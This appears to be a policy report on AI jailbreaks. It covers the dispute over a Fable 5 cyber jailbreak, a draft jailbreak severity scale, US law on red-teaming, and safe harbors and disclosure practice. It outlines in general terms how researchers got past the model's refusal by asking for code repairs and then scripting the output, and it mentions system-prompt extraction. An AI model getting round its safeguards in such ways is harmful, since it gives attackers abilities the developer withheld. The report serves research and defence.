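Anthropic had privately shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

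According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that this is ordinary defensive work. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so a developer cannot remove its ability to find flaws without damaging its ability to repair them.

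Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, noted that an attacker could use this process to find flaws in code. But he added that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's notable ability to find several flaws and chain them together into an attack without human help.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of Mythos's class are very good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model. Moussouris also acknowledged that colleagues who shared her view had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter is useful evidence of what security professionals were already doing with other models, but it is weak evidence of how far Amazon's researchers got.

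### What nobody published

Amazon has not published its report, and the government did not publish a technical assessment. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the concern. On 12 June the company had only verbal evidence from officials and a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

The other companies' findings are also missing. Officials told Fox Business that six companies had found the workaround, while Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government one potential jailbreak. The six companies may have found the same method independently, which would suggest that attackers could easily find it too. Or some may only have passed on what they heard from Amazon.

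The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since Mythos's approved users already have most of what a way around Fable's safeguards would give them. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls some weeks earlier over a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that organisation's access without any such threat.

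Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and asked whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop. A White House official told Axios that an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was completely unrelated. There is too little public evidence to tell how much each reason mattered.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The company says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that about the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the claim that Fable's full hacking abilities had been available to the public.

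The 99% figure applies to one technique. Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that slight rewording could make prompts that OpenAI had blocked work again. Anthropic has not said how well the new classifier handles variations on Amazon's method.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, so customers cannot tell how much of their ordinary work it disrupts. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called this the harm she had predicted, and added that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was at least partly wrong, since Anthropic did block the technique, but she seems to have been right that blocking it would hurt defenders.

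### A scale from 0 to 4

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic noted that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Soon afterwards it published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, but Anthropic doesn't give an exact multiple. With a multiple of 3, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one (3³). With a multiple of 5, it would be 125 times as serious (5³).

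A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| **Breadth** | How many targets, tasks or types of attack one method covers | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target |
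| **Ease of weaponisation** | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the method to a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or might as well be |

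Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, so output that helps only beginners scores lower than output that helps experts. Ease of weaponisation depends partly on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak could produce expert-level attacks but work only for somebody who has spent months learning to prompt the model.

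If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level:

```
capability gain = 0:  CJS-0
capability gain > 0:  gain + breadth + ease + discoverability → provisional level
final level ≥ provisional level
```

The last line means that raters may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is very dangerous, because the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, or because it becomes worse when combined with others.

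Because the four scores are added together, a powerful method that only one trusted researcher knows could get the same total as a much weaker one that is all over the internet, even though the first calls for secrecy and a careful repair and the second for a quick patch. Anyone who reports a CJS level should therefore also give the four scores.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's rating depends on the date. The flaw was in Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to record what they do, and it let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers.

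If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, they would have gained a way into servers all over the world. Capability gain would be well above zero, and the other three scores would also count.

Suppose somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker learns nothing new. Capability gain is therefore zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

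The example also shows why raters need to be able to raise the level. A method that could find only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, even in 2021, because it works on a single vulnerability, so the total could understate how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise the level for a novel, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even when the method is narrow or unreliable.

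Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, the system that security teams have long used to score software flaws. CVSS scores the flaw itself, so Log4Shell kept its score of 10 out of 10 after it became public. A CJS level instead describes what a jailbreak adds. Once Log4Shell was public, a jailbreak that merely found it would have added almost nothing, even though the flaw was still extremely dangerous because many servers remained unpatched for months.

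### Scoring the two accounts of Fable

The two sides' descriptions of Amazon's finding imply different ratings. The entries below are inferred from those descriptions; neither side issued them.

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero or close to it, since weaker models did the same | Very high, since the public could get Mythos's abilities |
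| Breadth | Low to moderate: one kind of task, but possibly many programs | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate: a simple request, then manual steps | Probably high |
| Discoverability | High, because the request was so ordinary | High, because six companies found it |
| **Level** | CJS-0, or not far above it | Near CJS-4 |

The two sides hardly differ on discoverability. Most of the gap comes from capability gain, which depends on whether the bypass let users do anything that weaker models could not. A laboratory could test this. With the scale, both sides would have seen on the first day that they needed that test, but the scale could not have made them accept the result. An official who believed that Anthropic was hiding something would have wanted someone else to run the test.

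### Who does the rating

The companies drafting the scale sell the products it would grade. A low rating can spare a developer an expensive repair, bad publicity, and perhaps an export control. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because a developer that scores capability gain as zero never goes on to score the other axes.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience leading FAR.AI, an outside organization that tests models for many developers before release. Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe the problems are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

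In the scale's defence, the companies do not all have the same interests. Amazon reported the jailbreak that Anthropic called minor. Published criteria also let outsiders score a jailbreak themselves and challenge a rating that seems too lenient, and Anthropic has asked academics, civil society and governments for criticism. But outsiders need the details of a jailbreak to score it, and in June those details apparently went to one expert, whom Anthropic had picked. According to Axios, the administration regarded that expert as a "radical Democrat".

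CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate the risk. Its four axes for rating jailbreaks are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the method). Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent.

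Routine testing of rival models would have provided the comparison that mattered most in June. But a government can also have a stake in a rating, especially if it has already quarrelled with the company. An assessor would be more credible if neither the government nor the company could choose or dismiss it.

### A baseline that moves

Capability gain falls as other tools improve, even if the jailbroken model stays the same. A technique rated severe in June may be rated informational by December because a competitor has released a stronger model. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

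Severity is harder to judge when competitors' models are badly defended. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Anthropic counts "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools. If that includes what those models can do after a cheap jailbreak, one company's poor safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks at every other company. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own failure added little, even as attackers' abilities kept growing.

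The best reply is that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in Fable barely slows them down but inconveniences the programmers whose harmless requests the new classifier stops. Under the draft, as SecurityBrief New Zealand explains it, a jailbreak that only helps with familiar attacks can still count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources they require.

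This is a good argument for using capability gain to decide what a developer should repair first, but a poor one for using it to judge whether the overall danger is acceptable. A government that wants to know what attackers can do with all the available models needs a measure that does not reset whenever a new model comes out.

### Only cybersecurity

A jailbreak that got a model to help with a biological weapon would have no CJS level, although much of the testing for universal jailbreaks has concerned such weapons. The breadth and discoverability criteria would be easy enough to apply to biology, but capability gain would be much harder to score. A tester can run an exploit against a copy of the software to see whether it works, then give other models the same task, but nobody can safely test instructions for a weapon this way.

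The Log4Shell reasoning is also less reassuring outside computing. When a software flaw becomes public, developers can patch it, so publication helps defenders as well as attackers. Publishing a way to make a dangerous pathogen does not help defenders as quickly. A jailbreak that only repeated the published method would add little, but the method might remain dangerous for decades.

FAR.AI's leaderboard can cover chemical, biological and cyber attacks because it uses the attacker's cost, which is comparable across subjects. But cost measures how hard a safeguard is to break, not what the attacker gains by breaking it. Anthropic's narrower scale is at least meant to measure that gain, and it may be a better start, even if it works for only one subject, than a scale that works badly for all of them.

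Anthropic says it will use the framework to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. It says it will start work on preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one in active use against power grids or banks. It also invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have revised the scale, and no government or standards body appears to have adopted it.

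## When testing a model's restrictions is permitted

Suppose four people send the same jailbreak prompt to the same model, and each gets working malware. One is a contractor the developer hired to attack its safeguards. One is a university researcher who has no permission but reports the weakness to the developer and deletes the reply. One is a customer who wondered whether the prompt would work. The last is a thief who uses the malware to steal passwords.

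The four conversations may look identical in the developer's records. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know who had permission, why each person jailbroke the model and what happened to the malware afterwards. The contractor was hired to do it. The researcher had a better purpose than the customer, but both broke the developer's terms, so the same act can be good-faith research and a breach of contract. For the thief, the jailbreak was one step in a crime, as in Microsoft's account of the Storm-2139 group.

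### What the developers' terms allow

Anthropic's usage policy bans unauthorised jailbreaking only when it is intentional. The ban also applies to customers of a shop that has built a chatbot on Claude. A researcher who wants to jailbreak the shop's chatbot therefore needs Anthropic's permission, even if the shop consents.

The policy's exception for security research lets customers use Claude to look for flaws in systems they own, in systems whose owner has agreed, or within an authorised bug bounty. The exception is part of the rules against breaking into computers and does not extend to Claude's own restrictions. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to get round the guardrails of other companies' services.

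Anthropic authorises some jailbreak testing by internal and external red teamers. Security and life-science professionals with adjusted safeguards may face fewer restrictions, but the policy doesn't present those adjustments as permission to bypass the rest.

OpenAI's current usage policies likewise forbid circumventing its safeguards, but the company pays invited testers to circumvent its biological safeguards. It also encourages hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws through its bug bounty.

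A company that welcomes security research may still forbid jailbreaking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that their promises to researchers mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers who followed every rule could not know in advance what the company would decide. These terms date from early 2024, and companies have changed some of them since.

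### Three legal questions

Testing a model without the company's authorisation can raise three questions under US law. The table applies them to someone who types a jailbreak prompt into their own account.

| Legal question | What it depends on | Who can act | The jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether the tester broke terms they had accepted | The company | Usually a breach, unless the company gave permission |
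| Unauthorised access, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Whether the tester entered a computer, or part of one, without authorisation | The company and, in many cases, prosecutors | Unsettled |
| Circumvention, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Whether the tester got round a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | The company and, if the act was wilful and for profit, prosecutors | Probably not a violation, according to the Copyright Office |

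Breach of contract is the most likely of the three, and the usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers whose accounts were suspended at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work. It did so without warning or refunds, and the artist had to open new accounts to finish the project.

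The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is an anti-hacking law from 1986. A thief who uses a stolen access key has clearly entered without permission, but it is much less clear that a customer who logs in normally and then types something forbidden has done so. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the act by searching a database he was entitled to use, even for a forbidden reason. That ruling helps the customer, but the court left open whether limits written only in a contract can ever make access unauthorized. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could try to sue a researcher under the act, though they note that applying it to attacks on AI models is legally complicated.

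In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defines this as testing a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It also may not cover a researcher who gets a model to produce racist text, since such text is probably not a "security flaw".

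Section 1201 dates from 1998 and concerns breaking digital locks, such as the encryption on a film disc. In 2024, the Copyright Office considered whether a model's guardrails are locks in this sense.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), his proposal would also have covered sharing techniques for exposing that bias. HackerOne, the industry group Hacking Policy Council and several academics asked for a wider exemption that included research into other harmful outputs. The groups that license copy protection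 for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that it might cover any disc player containing AI.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it. A company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account, and an exemption would not restore it.

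She then examined the three kinds of barrier that the researchers had described.

- **Accounts.** A login does control access, and hacking past one could violate section 1201. But the researchers used valid passwords, sometimes for new accounts they had opened after a ban. Most federal district courts that have considered the matter do not treat this as circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who spaces out requests to stay under the cap is complying with it.
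- **Guardrails.** To count under section 1201, a measure must require something, such as a password, before it gives access to a work. Guardrails do not work like this, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts get through them.

Even if guardrails did control access, she doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them in the legal sense. Based on the evidence she had, AI systems process such a prompt the same way as any other, so the user defeats the safeguard's purpose without disabling it. She distinguished this from jailbreaking a phone, which gives access to the operating system.

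The researchers also argued that fear of section 1201 was discouraging this work. The Register did not insist on evidence of a threatened lawsuit, but she wanted at least one example of research that the law had stopped, and she found none. One team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions, so the obstacle was again access to accounts rather than the law. She also listed studies that had gone ahead on commercial platforms without apparent trouble, including the large ChatGPT experiment by Shen and colleagues.

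The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who drop a project out of fear seldom publish anything about it. But her main argument does not depend on missing examples. If section 1201 does not apply to jailbreak prompts, an exemption from it would not permit anything new, though it might reassure researchers.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that also advised on the decision, agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. It argued that prompting a model to reveal its system prompt does circumvent a technical measure, because developers train models not to reveal it. This is the best case for applying section 1201 to jailbreaking, because a system prompt is an existing text that copyright might protect, and the jailbreak gives the user access to it. Getting a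 model to write new malware does not give the user access to an existing work in the same way.

NTIA supported an exemption and also suggested reading the existing exemption for security research broadly enough to cover some AI research. The Register declined, partly because that exemption is limited to devices that the researcher lawfully acquired or has the owner's authorisation to test. She had "significant reservations" about dropping those limits for servers owned by other companies, which pay for the computing that tests use.

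The Librarian of Congress followed the Register of Copyrights' advice in full and refused the exemption, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). This is better news for researchers than it sounds, because the Register warned that granting the exemption could have implied that everyone outside it was breaking the law, when they probably were not. But her reasoning does not bind a court, and it rests on a record she considered thin. She also said she was not approving of people who open new accounts to break a platform's terms.

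The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that in October 2026 the Office sorted the current round's requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The overview does not list the classes, so it does not show whether anyone has asked again about AI research. Any exemption from this round would start in October 2027. Supporters of an AI exemption would do best to submit a concrete case of section 1201 preventing a test, which was missing in 2024.

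### A safe harbor for researchers

If a company's own terms are the main obstacle to testing, the company can change them. Longpre and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily offer a "safe harbor", a promise to protect anyone who follows agreed rules.

The legal part of the promise covers all three questions in the table. The company would waive the terms that forbid the test, treat the test as authorised under the CFAA and make no claim under section 1201. It could not make promises for prosecutors or other people who might sue, but if someone else sued, it would say publicly that the research was in good faith.

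The technical part protects the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers. It would also hear appeals against suspensions and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and promptly report what they find. They would normally keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

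Longpre and colleagues argue that without these promises, the threat of suspension affects what people study. Much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and attack without risking an account. Some researchers may also choose milder subjects to avoid trouble. Companies' access programmes do not fully solve this, because applicants with friends at the company seem to do better and others may never get an answer.

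This evidence comes partly from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it could understate the problem. It could also overstate it, because people who have lost accounts have more reason than most to join a campaign for safe harbors.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain the safe harbor's protection just by calling a request for malware research. It protects people based on how they behave, whoever they are, and anyone who claims it has to show afterwards that they followed the rules. The thief with the stolen passwords could not show this, and theft would still be illegal. Companies could also keep enforcing their policies against misuse.

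This works well for lawsuits, because nobody has to decide who was acting in good faith until afterward. It works less well for suspending accounts, because a platform has to decide whether to cut someone off during the conversation. By the time anyone reviews the case, an attacker may already have the answer.

Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers, and they propose two ways to do it. A university or non-profit could vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse of the API keys it issues. Or the company could keep suspending accounts as it does now but run a fair and open appeals process. Attackers would gain very little from an appeals process because their accounts would already be suspended, but honest researchers would have to wait in the middle of a study. Vetting avoids that delay but could exclude people without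 an institution, such as some of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed.

Some tests would remain illegal regardless of what a company promised. In some places, it is a crime to knowingly make a model generate certain content, such as sexual images of children, even for research. Longpre and colleagues want governments to give clear guidance on such testing and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

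### What companies have done since

OpenAI was the first to respond. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to research into "model vulnerability" and to academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected. That June, three of them wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) that AI safety research still lacked the protections that Congress encourages companies to give security research.

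In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can use. It builds on a 2022 version that many companies had adopted for ordinary software. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new version was also meant to build on the Justice Department's policy. The new version also covers unintended behaviour and outputs, which a policy about security flaws might miss.

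Under HackerOne's guidance for its existing safe harbor, research done for extortion does not count as good faith, and researchers should ask first when they are unsure. If a researcher and a company disagree about good faith, HackerOne tells them to look to common practice in security research. That standard is still vague, but it is fairer to researchers than letting the company decide alone.

A standard text protects people only once the company that owns the system adopts it. Anthropic's usage policy still requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking, with no general exception for good-faith research. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have run programmes that invite attacks on particular safeguards. These programmes help people who want to test those safeguards, but they do little for researchers who want to study something the company hasn't thought of or would prefer not to hear about.

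### Publish, report or keep quiet

Someone who has found a jailbreak can publish it at once, report it privately or tell nobody. The rules above affect this choice, because a researcher who broke the terms to find the jailbreak may lose their account by reporting it.

When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after the export-control dispute, Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme where researchers can privately submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. The announcement doesn't mention payment, which Anthropic's earlier bounties offered. It also doesn't specify which tests the company authorises, so a careful researcher would check the programme's rules before starting.

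Publishing a jailbreak immediately warns customers, lets other researchers check the claim, and prevents the company from concealing it. It also gives attackers the method before the company has had a chance to respond. Anthropic's draft severity scale counts discoverability, so publication can raise a jailbreak's rating even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it makes a jailbreak look less serious when the reporter is more discreet, so the company may feel less pressure to fix it. This seems to be a practical concern, since Gleave has complained that developers do not guarantee to act on FAR.AI's findings. A deadline helps because the company knows the details will come out eventually.

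Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Longpre and colleagues borrow that figure. It suits ordinary software, where a repair usually removes the flaw. A jailbreak may have no complete repair, and Anthropic's scale covers cases that exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. If 90 days pass without a fix, the researcher must either publish a method that still works or waive the deadline that gave the company a reason to hurry.

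Keeping a jailbreak secret avoids helping attackers only until someone else finds the same method. It also means the developer isn't told what to fix. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who, without clear guidance, share results only with a few close contacts. Other people then cannot reproduce the work, and the public may not learn of a serious weakness for a long time.

For most serious jailbreaks, the best of the three options seems to be reporting privately with a deadline, then publishing an account that leaves out the working prompt. The studies that the Register reviewed in 2024 took similar precautions, such as redacting harmful replies or printing only a few shortened examples. Withholding details means outsiders have to take more on trust. In the Fable dispute, Amazon's report stayed private, and outsiders could not even settle how serious the finding was.

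A jailbreak that works on one company's model sometimes works on other companies' models, so reporting it to only one company leaves the others unwarned. Delaying publication gives less protection for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.
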